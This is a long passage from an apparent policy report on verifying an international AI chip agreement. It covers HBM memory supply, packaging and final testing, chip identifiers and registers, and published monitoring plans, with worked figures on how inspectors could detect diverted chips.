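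Taller stacks fail more often. If each layer joins successfully 99% of the time, 92% of eight-layer stacks will work, and 89% of twelve-layer stacks will. From 12,000 good dies, a manufacturer would get about 1,380 working eight-layer stacks or 890 working twelve-layer stacks.

The newest generation, HBM4, uses a logic process for the base die, according to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026). Each stack has one base die, so inspectors could compare the number of base dies leaving a logic fab with the number of stacks a memory maker declares.

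### Why AI chips need the bandwidth

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each step the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. This sets a minimum time per step:

$$\text{time per step} \ge \frac{\text{data read}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}$$

Nvidia's B300 chip can read 8 terabytes a second from its HBM, so a model with 80 gigabytes of weights needs at least 10 milliseconds for each step. Naji's *Total Recall*, a report from the investment bank William Blair, gives the bandwidth of a module of DDR5, the standard memory in servers, as 50 to 100 gigabytes a second, and that of one stack of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, as 1.2 to 1.3 terabytes a second. At the DDR5 module's top speed, the same step would take 0.8 seconds. One reading of the weights can serve many users at once, but each user still has to wait for it.

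HBM gets its bandwidth more from the number of connections than from the speed of each one. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data lines, which fit only because the stack sits right beside the logic die.

### Three producers and a shortage

In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue and Samsung 33%, both of South Korea, while Micron of the United States had 18%. 박 (2026) reported these rounded figures, from the market tracker Counterpoint Research, in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Shares can move a lot in a year, although the same three companies still supply nearly all HBM. Because the figures are shares of revenue, inspectors can't use them to work out how many stacks each company ships.

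Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, has sent samples of HBM3E to Chinese chip designers and plans limited production by the end of the year. Only 20% to 30% of its output works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. XMC, a smaller Chinese manufacturer, has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed any production.

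Estimates of Chinese output are as uncertain for memory as for logic dies. In 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and XMC will supply enough stacks for 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, or about 960,000 stacks at four per chip. Even that estimate looks high if CXMT is only now starting limited production.

The three large producers can't keep up with demand either. SK Hynix told investors that customers were switching to shorter stacks because the same capacity yields more of them. Micron expects the memory shortage to last beyond 2027 (김, 2026, *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중*), though it plans to add HBM packaging capacity in Singapore in the first half of 2027. Nvidia has reportedly considered cutting the memory of its planned Rubin Ultra chip from 1 terabyte to as little as 192 gigabytes.

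A shortage of HBM helps inspectors because a cheater would have trouble buying large quantities unnoticed. But it also pushes designers to put less memory in each chip, so inspectors who assumed last year's amount per chip would underestimate how many chips a shipment could support.

### Where the stacks go

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring HBM production is feasible because so few companies make it. As a last resort, governments could stop production. The case for monitoring is stronger if nearly all HBM goes into AI chips, because monitoring would then disrupt few other industries.

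Most HBM evidently goes into AI chips, but there doesn't seem to be a reliable published figure for the share that goes elsewhere. Some goes into networking equipment for data centres, the subject of TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026), and some into processors for scientific supercomputers. Epoch assumes that Nvidia takes 52% of the world's HBM in 2026. Other AI chip designers, such as Google, AMD and Amazon, share the remaining 48% with non-AI users, so the non-AI share must be well below that.

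Even a small share of the stacks could matter. If the 5.9 million chips that Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2026 carry eight stacks each, they use about 47 million stacks. If that is 52% of the total, the world makes roughly 90 million a year. One percent of those would supply more than 110,000 eight-stack chips. An agreement therefore couldn't allow sales for "other uses" without checking them. The three producers know who their customers are, so their sales records would quickly show whether the stacks went to other uses.

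### A ceiling on chip output

Memory shipments also give inspectors a way to check what a packaging plant declares. The number of HBM-equipped chips it can have made is limited by

$$\text{chips} \le \frac{\text{opening stock} + \text{stacks received} - \text{closing stock}}{\text{stacks per chip}}$$

If a plant receives a million stacks, has none in stock at the start or end of the year, and puts eight on each chip, it can't have made more than 125,000 chips. If it declares 110,000 chips, those account for 880,000 stacks, and the operator has to explain what happened to the other 120,000, enough for 15,000 more chips.

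The check is most useful when combined with the account for logic dies. An operator who hid 12,000 good dies as scrap, as in the earlier fab example, would also need 48,000 unrecorded memory stacks to use them, because each two-die chip takes eight stacks. The stacks usually come from another company, often in another country, so somebody would have to falsify a second set of books. The protection would be weaker in a country that made its own dies and memory, because one government could arrange both falsifications.

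In practice the ceiling moves with the design of the chip, the losses in packaging and the stock on hand.

| What happens to a million new stacks | Most chips possible |
|---|---|
| Eight per chip, no losses, no earlier stock | 125,000 |
| Eight per chip, 20% of chips fail in packaging | 100,000 |
| Four per chip, as in the Ascend 950DT | 250,000 |
| Eight per chip, plus 400,000 stacks from an earlier stockpile | 175,000 |

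The number of stacks per chip makes the biggest difference here, but inspectors can check it by looking at the product. Losses are harder to verify. If an operator claims that 20% of its chips fail when only 5% do, it can hide 18,750 working chips out of 125,000. Inspectors would have to count the failures, as they would a fab's rejects.

Inspectors would also have to account for the delay between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip that uses it, which Epoch assumes is five months. If they compared one month's memory shipments with the same month's chips, they would find large discrepancies whenever production was growing, so they would need to follow batches or compare totals over a longer period.

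### The stacks Huawei bought in advance

The United States announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. In August 2024, The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM* relayed a report that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM in anticipation of export controls, and that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half of the year.

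Patel and colleagues put the total at 13 million stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million. Seven million of Samsung's stacks arrived in the month between the announcement and enforcement. By their figures, the stockpile was enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each.

Epoch works out how much Huawei had left at the start of 2026. The calculation is in gigabytes, but since each stack held 16, it converts easily:

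| | Million stacks |
|---|---|
| Chinese purchases before the controls | 13.0 |
| Huawei's part, assuming 80% | 10.4 |
| Used for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, four stacks each | 1.5 |
| Used for 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, eight stacks each | 6.1 |
| Left for 2026 | 2.8 |

The figures for HBM stacks used assume that 20% of chips failed in packaging. At the same failure rate, the remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. If only 10% failed, Huawei would have enough left for 410,000. Patel and colleagues had expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, so the two estimates differ on whether China had a substantial amount left.

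Huawei also got HBM after the controls took effect. Patel and colleagues report that two Asian distributors supplied non-functional chips with HBM attached, presumably so that buyers could remove and reuse the memory. They think this route closed after they exposed it, though others may exist. Epoch's admittedly speculative estimate is that smuggled memory spared enough of the stockpile in 2025 for another 150,000 chips. If stacks can be recovered from a finished package, inspectors shouldn't treat a stack as used up once a plant has mounted it, and would have to control scrapped packages too.

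A chip agreement could easily set off the same rush. Governments would probably negotiate it in public for years, giving buyers much more notice than Samsung's customers had. As under nuclear safeguards, each government would have to report its existing stock for inspectors to verify. False reports would be a serious risk, as they were in North Korea. But old memory doesn't always suit new chips. Huawei's stockpiled 16-gigabyte stacks don't fit the 950DT, whose four positions each need at least 24 gigabytes and a faster type of memory.

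### Chips without HBM

Epoch expects half of Huawei's 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 to be the Ascend 950PR, which it thinks uses memory similar to LPDDR, the low-power type found in phones. The 950PR has the same computing dies as the 950DT, so comparing the two shows fairly directly how much the cheaper memory reduces performance. The figures below are manufacturers' specifications reported by Epoch, not measurements. The last column is calculated using the formula above.

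| Chip | Memory | Peak computing speed (4-bit) | Bandwidth | Minimum time to read 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | HBM | 13.5 petaflops | 8 TB/s | 10 ms |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM | 2 petaflops | 4 TB/s | 20 ms |
| Ascend 950PR | Probably similar to LPDDR | 2 petaflops | 1.6 TB/s | 50 ms |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 | Graphics memory | 2 petaflops | 1.6 TB/s | 50 ms |

The 950PR has 60% less memory bandwidth than the 950DT but the same peak computing speed. The lower bandwidth does little harm when a model processes a user's prompt, because the chip handles many tokens together and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches. Huawei markets the 950PR for this task. Bandwidth matters more when the model generates its answer, because the chip then spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

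Patel and colleagues consider graphics and low-power memory unsuitable for leading language models, because running these models at scale and training them with modern reinforcement learning both involve generating a lot of text. Initial training is more like reading a prompt, so chips with slower memory might manage it at a higher cost. Negotiators of an agreement meant mainly to limit training therefore couldn't assume that a chip without HBM was harmless. Epoch adds that new algorithms could make such chips more useful.

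Designers can also put a type of memory called SRAM on the logic die itself. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes it as extremely fast but low in density. With 500 megabytes on each chip, a developer would need 160 chips to hold the 80-gigabyte model. This design gives up capacity rather than bandwidth, and it requires many more logic dies, which inspectors at the fab would be more likely to notice.

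Together, these routes greatly weaken the ceiling in China's case. By Epoch's figures, domestic HBM supports only 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026. Stockpiled and smuggled HBM supports another 510,000, and the other 750,000 need no HBM. Inspectors who counted only the HBM made in China would underestimate Huawei's output by a factor of about six.

### Converting ordinary memory lines

A memory maker could also convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Chinese firms could make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafer capacity. Ten million stacks would be enough for 1.25 million chips with eight stacks each.

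CXMT lacked the extra equipment to make the vias and stack the dies. US export controls cover some of it, but Patel and colleagues say that CXMT could still buy advanced via-making machines from Japan and that older stacking machines are slower but add little cost. According to estimates that Epoch takes from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues work, CXMT will start 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

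TrendForce, another market tracker, relays an estimate that a gigabyte of HBM takes four times the manufacturing capacity of a gigabyte of standard DRAM, so a line converted to HBM would make only a quarter as many gigabytes. This lost output was a deterrent to commercial firms in mid-2026, because standard DRAM prices were surging while HBM prices were lower than a year before, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). It would matter less to a government that wanted AI chips at any price.

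Inspectors would learn little from counting all DRAM wafers, since most have nothing to do with AI. HBM differs from other DRAM in its vias and stacking, so it would make more sense to put counters at those steps and track sales of the machines involved. But companies other than the memory maker can also do this work. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are developing the same skills, so the number of sites to watch could grow.

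### The six questions

1. Must every AI chip pass through it? No, although the leading ones do. A count of HBM would need a partner that also covers chips with other memory, such as a count of logic dies.

2. How few sites are there? Three companies run nearly all current production, but a company may make the dies at one site and stack them at another. Chinese plants would add to the list even before they produced much.

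3. Can the output be counted? Yes, exactly, once the stacks are finished. Inspectors should record the capacity and generation of each stack as well, because these determine which chips can use it.

4. How close is it to a usable chip? About two months on Epoch's timetable, if the owner already has logic dies and a packaging plant. A stack is useless for AI without them, but it keeps for years.

5. How hard is it to copy in secret? Hard, judging by CXMT's low yields after years of open effort. Hidden stocks and quiet conversion at a declared memory plant are more likely problems than a secret factory.

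6. Can controlled products be told from exempt ones? Ordinary HBM is easy to tell from other memory. Custom designs are harder, and outside experts already disagree about one of them: Tom's Hardware lists the 950PR's memory as HBM, while Epoch thinks it probably isn't. A limit based on bandwidth would avoid arguments over the name.

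## Packaging and final testing

Logic dies and memory stacks enter a packaging plant as separate parts and leave as finished AI chips. Inspectors could count the chips there, whereas at a fab or a memory plant they would have to estimate how many chips the output could become. Unfortunately, packaging is also probably the easiest of the three stages to copy. Chinese companies already package AI chips in large numbers, although China is well behind in making the dies and memory.

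### How the parts become one chip

A logic die exchanges data with its memory over thousands of wires, which are too fine for the substrate, the base under an ordinary chip. Most AI chips therefore have an extra layer of dense wiring between the dies and the substrate. Engineers call this layer an interposer if it is a single sheet. A silicon interposer usually has no transistors, so an older fab can make it. 2.5D packaging places the dies side by side on the wiring layer, while 3D packaging stacks them.

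The leading process is TSMC's CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) describes how machines first bond several dies to a silicon interposer with tiny solder bumps, then bond the interposer to the substrate. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two logic dies and eight HBM stacks in this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

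Intel's rival process, EMIB, replaces the full-size interposer with small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate where dies need to exchange data, which should make it cheaper. ASE, a large Taiwanese packaging contractor, uses up to 12 layers of fine metal wiring. Inspectors could compare interposer and chip counts at TSMC, but they would have to count bridges or substrates at Intel.

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, and estimates for 2026 differ. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cites a range of 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month, while Tom's Hardware gives just over 106,000. DIGITIMES had earlier forecast 88,000 by the end of the year. The figures for Intel come from TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*, and those for SJ Semiconductor, the main Chinese company in this field, come from TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor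 Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026).

| Company | Estimated capacity for 2.5D packaging |
|---|---|
| TSMC | 106,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026 |
| TSMC's outside contractors | Another 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 |
| Intel | Equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month in 2027, and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028 |
| SJ Semiconductor | No figure in wafers; about 8% of the world market in 2024 |

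Wafer counts are a poor measure of how many chips a plant can make because packages are growing. *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (Tom's Hardware) reports that TSMC expects to make interposers of about 12,000 mm² in 2028. A 300 mm wafer has room for at most five of those, and fewer in practice because it is round.

### What happens at final testing

The fab tests each die while it is still on the wafer, but joining the parts can damage them, and nobody can test the whole chip until it is assembled. Machines therefore run the finished unit under different conditions to measure its speed and identify which parts work. As with a single die, the manufacturer can switch off faulty sections, so two units with identical parts may get different performance grades.

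A unit also usually gets its permanent identity around this point. Manufacturers write numbers into silicon by blowing microscopic fuses, which they can't restore. They may already have numbered each die at the fab, but a Blackwell chip contains two logic dies and only becomes one item when the packaging plant joins them. That would be the natural time to enter the chip in an international register, along with its grade and the numbers of the dies and memory stacks inside it.

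Testing takes a growing share of production time. Tom's Hardware reports that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as Nvidia's previous generation, and that its successor, Rubin, could take up to seven times as long. Inspectors could use testing time to check a plant's declared output. If each unit needs half an hour on a tester that runs 600 hours a month, ten testers can handle at most 12,000 units a month. However, a plant that wanted to cheat could skip the test and accept some defective units.

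### Counting parts in and chips out

Suppose a packaging plant receives 500 wafers with 60 logic dies on each, and the fab's test map marks 70% of the dies as good. The plant also receives 80,000 HBM stacks. It puts 1,000 good dies into storage and uses the rest to assemble 10,000 chips, each with two dies and eight stacks. At final testing, 9,800 chips pass and 200 fail.

| | Logic dies | HBM stacks |
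|---|---|---|
| Received | 30,000 | 80,000 |
| Failed at the fab, destroyed here | 9,000 | none |
| Added to storage | 1,000 | none |
| In the 9,800 chips that passed | 19,600 | 78,400 |
| In the 200 chips that failed, destroyed | 400 | 1,600 |
| Missing | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose the operator steals 100 working chips and reports 300 failures instead of 200. The reported totals still add up, but inspectors who ask to see the rejects will find 100 too few. If the operator temporarily adds the stolen chips to the reject pile, inspectors can retest a sample, as at the fab. A third of the pile would work, so ten retests would give them a 98% chance of finding at least one working chip.

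The operator could also build 100 dummies from the 9,000 dies that failed at the fab, so inspectors need to see those dies destroyed too. The dummies would need 800 memory stacks or convincing imitations. If the register listed the number of every die and stack, inspectors could open a few rejects and check the parts inside against it.

High yields make this kind of cheating harder. TSMC claims that 98% to 99% of its current large packages succeed, so a plant that reported losing 10% would attract attention. Cheating is easier to hide in newer processes, where yields can be lower. TrendForce relays a report that Intel's yields for its latest version of EMIB are approaching 90%, which would mean about 1,000 rejects for every 10,000 chips assembled.

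Companies also divide the work. TrendForce reports that TSMC has outsourced some simpler products and that contractors have begun to do the harder first step of CoWoS. Another company may do the final testing. A single plant's records would then cover only part of the process, so inspectors would need to check shipments against receipts at every handover.

A packaging plant could run at any hour, so occasional visits would probably not be enough. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the START I nuclear arms treaty as a precedent for continuous monitoring at particular facilities. In a packaging plant, cameras and inspectors might watch the room where wafers are cut, the memory storage area, the exit from final testing and the place where rejects are destroyed.

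### Labels, fuses and secret keys

An agreement could require every AI chip to have a unique identifier, as Baker proposes. Governments would report each chip's identifier and location, and inspectors would compare the chips they found with this list. How much they could rely on a match would depend on the type of identifier.

| Identifier | How an inspector checks it | How someone could defeat it |
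|---|---|---|
| Label or engraving on the package | Reads it by eye or with a scanner | Remove it and print another |
| Number in the chip's fuses | Asks the chip for it through software | Make altered software return a different number |
| Secret key inside the chip | Sends a random message for the chip to sign with the key | Extract the key, or give two chips the same key at the factory |

In the last case, the register holds a matching public key, which lets an inspector check the signature but not forge one. Because the message is random, the owner cannot replay an old answer.

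Nvidia already sells chips with this kind of technology. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the H100 contains a private key, but it is unclear how well the key is protected. The Center for a New American Security's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes security modules on Nvidia's data-centre chips that check for genuine, up-to-date firmware, but says they are probably not robust against an attacker with physical access to the chip. This technology can therefore identify chips in ordinary commercial use, but it may not withstand tampering by a government that owns the chips and wants to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips secure enough for that would take at least two more years to develop.

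It also warns that a government might build a secret weakness into chips during production. If a factory put the same key in two chips, it could register one and hide the other, and each would pass inspection on its own. Inspectors would be more likely to prevent this if they were present when the factory wrote the keys. They could also inspect several data centres at once, as nuclear inspectors do to catch operators who borrow cylinders.

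In the meantime, physical access can make up for some of the weaknesses. An inspector at final testing could record the label, fuse number and public key together, then put a tamper-evident seal on the package, which would make it hard to swap one chip for another. These steps would not help locate a chip that had never been registered, but anyone who found one would have clear evidence of a violation.

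### Could somebody package chips in secret?

Packaging capacity can grow quickly. Epoch AI collected estimates that put TSMC's capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. If it reaches 130,000 at the end of 2026, as TecnoAndroid reports, it will have grown about ninefold in three years.

A newcomer would be slower than TSMC, which had experience, money and priority with suppliers. Equipment alone takes at least seven to nine months to arrive (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). New buildings take longer. JCET, a Chinese packaging company, announced a plant in Shanghai in June 2026 and expects to start production in the second half of 2028. TrendForce's *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026) counts nearly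 ten large Chinese projects announced between May and July 2026, some for cars and memory. SJ Semiconductor has also begun building a 10 billion yuan plant in Shanghai for 3D packaging (Li, 2026, *China advanced packaging maker SJ Semiconductor starts US$1.5bn 3DIC project*).

China is less constrained in packaging than in chip fabrication, where it lacks EUV scanners. Asia Times describes its packaging and testing industry as sophisticated and relatively immune to American technology controls. SJ Semiconductor had about 85% of the Chinese market for 2.5D packaging in 2024. Packaging several dies together brought in 5.3% of its revenue in 2022 and more than 56% by mid-2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026). The newspaper attributes the growth to Chinese AI chip designers looking for alternatives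 to CoWoS. Huawei, the best known of these designers, is a key partner of SJ Semiconductor, according to Wang's *SJ Semiconductor advances 3D packaging as key Huawei partner*.

Quality is harder to judge. The 20% packaging loss in Epoch's figures for Huawei is about ten times TSMC's stated failure rate, but it is an assumption, not a measurement. Packaging losses evidently haven't stopped Huawei from making hundreds of thousands of AI chips. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) suggests that Huawei could use advanced packaging to make up for its weaker logic dies, which would give China another reason to improve its packaging.

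A secret packaging line could be small. If each wafer carries ten interposers, 100,000 chips a year need about 830 wafers a month, less than 1% of TSMC's capacity. The line could sit inside a plant that openly packages processors for cars or servers, where clean rooms and deliveries of silicon would not look unusual. Its owner would still need engineers who had done similar work, as well as substrates. Even Intel reportedly has trouble getting enough good substrates for its newest process.

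The owner of a secret packaging plant would also need logic dies and suitable memory, so the plant is mainly a threat if parts have already gone missing from the accounts or come from old stock. Huawei, for example, got dies from TSMC through Sophgo and could have them packaged elsewhere, so inspectors at TSMC's own packaging plants would never have seen the finished chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre. They note that no other company matches TSMC's packaging in both scale and yield. That makes TSMC a good place to begin counting, but someone packaging chips in secret could manage with a much smaller scale and a lower yield. Tracking from the fab onwards probably protects better against secret packaging than TSMC's lead does, because inspectors would notice missing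 dies even if they never found the plant that packaged them.

### The six questions

1. Must every AI chip pass through it? Every chip needs some kind of packaging and testing, but not necessarily at an advanced plant. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has its graphics memory beside it on the circuit board and doesn't need an interposer. An agreement that covered such chips would have to include more ordinary packaging plants.

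2. How few sites are there? TSMC's packaging is all in Taiwan for now, and even the wafers it makes in Arizona go there by air. But the company plans to package chips in Arizona too, and contractors in Taiwan and China are expanding. The number of sites will probably rise faster than the number of leading fabs.

3. Can the output be counted? Yes, and more easily than at either earlier stage. The count is reliable only if inspectors also see the incoming parts and the rejects.

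4. How close is it to a usable chip? A unit that has passed final testing is one, and needs only a board, power and cooling. In nuclear terms it is closer to use than even plutonium metal. Inspectors learn most about how many chips exist here, but have the least time to react if some disappear.

5. How hard is it to copy in secret? Easier than making either logic dies or HBM, though still a job for experienced engineers with specialised machines.

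6. Can controlled products be told from exempt ones? Often by sight. TSMC's largest packages in mass production have interposers of about 4,700 mm² and up to 12 HBM stacks, while a phone processor is roughly 100 mm². Some server processors also use advanced packaging, so appearance alone won't always settle the question. The test machines can measure speed and memory bandwidth directly, but the agreement would need to say whether a fast chip that its maker has slowed down counts as a slow one, especially if the owner could reverse the change.

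## Published plans for monitoring chip production

Since 2023, researchers have published several plans for monitoring AI chip production. Most propose starting the count at the fabs that make logic dies and tracking the chips through packaging to a data centre. They give much less detail on what inspectors would do inside the plants. No government has adopted any of the plans.

### From the fab to the register

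In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a way for governments to check whether anyone has trained a large AI model in breach of agreed rules. Each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in its memory, and the chip's owner would keep records of every training run. Inspectors would then choose chips at random and compare the saved copies with the records.

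Inspecting a sample of chips only works if inspectors choose from a complete list. If a company has 10,000 chips but reports only 8,000, it can do prohibited training on the other 2,000, which inspectors will never pick. Shavit included supply-chain monitoring mainly to prevent this.

He would count output at the high-end fabs. In 2023, fewer than two dozen fabs could work at 14 nm or below. The wafers then go to packaging plants, which he notes are less concentrated, so somebody would have to secure the wafers, and later the dies, at every step. If a batch went missing, the last holder would be responsible, which would give each company a reason to check the count before signing for a delivery. This would not help if sender and receiver were working together. When a chip reached its final owner, a consortium of governments would enter its number and owner in a register. Owners would report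 resales and damage, and an unusually large loss would lead to an investigation.

Shavit acknowledged gaps in his system. Manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features it needed, and governments might be unable to find them. The system would miss training runs small enough for those chips. He also did not solve the problem of a government sabotaging chips during production.

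Baker, writing at about the same time, worked out what a treaty might require. Governments would have three obligations:

- Chip features: AI chips must have certain design features, including a unique identifier, and keep them.
- Accounting: governments must report the location, specifications and identifier of every AI chip, and of every machine that makes them.
- Permitted locations: data-centre chips may only be in production plants, data centres, storage sites and plants that destroy old chips, or in transit between them for a limited time.

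Under the rule on locations, keeping AI chips in an undeclared warehouse would itself be a violation, so inspectors who found 500 chips in one would not have to prove who made them or what they were for.

Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft agreement sets deadlines for similar duties. Each country would submit a register of its chip clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. Before moving chips, a country would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had overseen its destruction, and nobody could salvage its parts without permission. The salvage rule would prohibit the method by which Chinese buyers apparently obtained memory attached to non-functional chips.

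### Four ways to get chips off the books

Besides the three ways of hiding production at a fab, Baker considered the diversion of chips that have already been recorded. He matched each of these with methods that nuclear or arms-control inspectors have used.

| Route | What inspectors could use |
|---|---|
| A declared fab under-reports its output | Instruments on the machines, checks on purchases of materials, monitoring at the exits |
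| A declared fab contains undeclared machines | Searches for extra machines, comparison of the building with its plans, checks on purchases, monitoring at the exits |
| A whole fab is undeclared | Satellites, suppliers' sales records, short-notice inspections of suspicious sites |
| Somebody diverts chips in transit | Cameras and GPS trackers during the journey, random checks after arrival |

The instruments on the machines would give inspectors a record independent of the operator's logs. Baker assumed that such instruments could check output without stopping production, and warned that costs could otherwise be much higher.

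Procurement checks compare what a fab buys with what it says it makes. If a fab buys 25,000 blank wafers and reports starting production on 20,000, inspectors can ask to see the other 5,000. Some will have been used in tests or broken, so this check works better for large discrepancies than small ones.

Perimeter monitoring, in which inspectors or their equipment watch a plant's exits around the clock, comes from the missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. At a missile factory, inspectors only had to check vehicles large enough to hold a missile. An AI chip fits in a coat pocket, and a handful would exceed the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for unmonitored chips. Perimeter monitoring at a chip plant would catch lorries full of undeclared wafers, but inspectors would have to search people to catch small thefts.

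By Baker's count, the system has at least five layers of defence against hidden chips: two or more against getting them to a secret site, two or more for finding them there, and human sources. If each layer had only a 40% chance of detecting a given violation, and all five worked independently, together they would detect it

$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%$$

of the time. He thinks some layers would do much better than 40%. But they are probably not independent, since a government that could interfere with the cameras at a plant could probably interfere with the other instruments there too.

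Baker described this system to show that methods with a nuclear precedent could be used to monitor chip production, and he stressed that he was not recommending it. He left open which chips and machines the methods would have to cover.

Fabs could also help check what kind of chip is being made. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), companies such as TSMC and SMIC see enough of their customers' designs to notice whether new chips exceed agreed performance limits, and independent laboratories could confirm this by taking finished chips apart. These checks would matter only under an agreement that restricted research into better AI chips. The paper also proposes cooperation with Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which sell chip design software. This seems less reliable, because a determined government could keep using the copies it already had.

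### Checking chips by number

Once a register exists, inspectors can pick identifiers from it at random and ask the owner to produce those chips. If $M$ chips are missing out of $N$ on the register, the number of checks needed to find at least one gap with probability $p$ is about

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-M/N)}$$

Baker used a version of this formula. The figures below assume a 90% chance and a register of 6 million chips, roughly the number Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

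| Chips missing | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,380 |
| 1,000 | 13,800 |
| 100 | 138,000 |

Random checks are a cheap way to detect a large diversion and an expensive way to detect a small one.

An owner who cannot produce a chip might claim to have shipped it the day before. To address this, Baker proposes that each site hold chips for a minimum period between receiving them and sending them on, so that inspectors always have time to ask for them. A more basic limitation is that inspectors can't ask for a chip that was never on the register. For those chips, he proposes the reverse check, in which inspectors count the chips in a room and compare some of the chips' numbers with the register.

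Both checks can fail if the inspector only reads a label. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men conspired to smuggle AI chips to China and, after the real servers had left, showed inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. If the allegations are true, an inspector who checked only the serial numbers could have found nothing missing.

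Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm that the equipment works, look for signs that someone has moved the labels, and check the people they meet against a list submitted in advance. Testing each chip's secret key would be a stronger check, because a dummy chip doesn't have one. They also suggest requiring owners to return particular chips at short notice. Nobody uses this method for export controls yet, but Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective.

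They are less confident in cameras, because someone could stage a remote video inspection or use AI to fake the feed. This is a problem for Baker's plan, which relies on video during transport. Another of their methods measures how quickly a chip replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. But this only works when the chip is switched on, so seals and delivery records would have to cover most of the time between the packaging plant and the data centre.

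### Which stages to watch

Baker's list of sites includes fabs, their most important suppliers, data centres, storage sites and plants that destroy chips. It has no separate entry for packaging or memory plants, even though a fab's output takes weeks to become usable chips.

The most specific answer comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues work at MIRI. The notes to a version of their draft on If Anyone Builds It suggest starting monitoring with HBM, logic dies and all later steps, including packaging, testing and server assembly. The notes also suggest adding key inputs such as EUV lithography machines.

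The plan also recommends stricter rules for chipmaking machines than for chips. Member countries would normally be allowed to buy AI chips from one another, but there would be no such presumption for the machines. Chips are useful for a few years, whereas a fab can keep making new ones for much longer. The concern is that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave, as North Korea left the NPT. Countries outside the agreement could buy neither chips nor machines, which would give them a reason to join.

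If monitoring failed, members could fall back on banning the production of AI chips. Inspectors would still have to visit fabs to check that they weren't making AI chips, which requires telling AI chips apart from other kinds. According to the notes, this is easy because AI chips currently have a lot of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. But Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably has no HBM, which suggests that the memory test alone is already unreliable.

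Any of these plans would need inspectors in Taiwan, which is not a party to the NPT. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan still accepts IAEA inspections, under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. They think a chip agreement could use the same arrangement. China would have to tolerate it, and might find that harder than in the nuclear case because Taiwan has a much larger share of the chip industry than of the nuclear industry.

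Barnett, also at MIRI, is more concerned with keeping the number of places to inspect small than with where to put inspectors. He recommends letting chipmaking equipment spread only to countries that would probably accept verification later. He would also discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. He thinks tracking new chips is much easier than finding those already sold, so governments should protect that advantage while they have it. He admits that nobody knows how much hardware can spread before monitoring becomes impossible.

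Export controls on equipment may not keep the industry as concentrated as Barnett hopes. They have slowed China's chipmakers, but they also give China a strong reason to develop its own machines, and Huawei has set up a company to develop them. The result could be a narrow supply chain among American allies and a second one in China that foreign governments know much less about.

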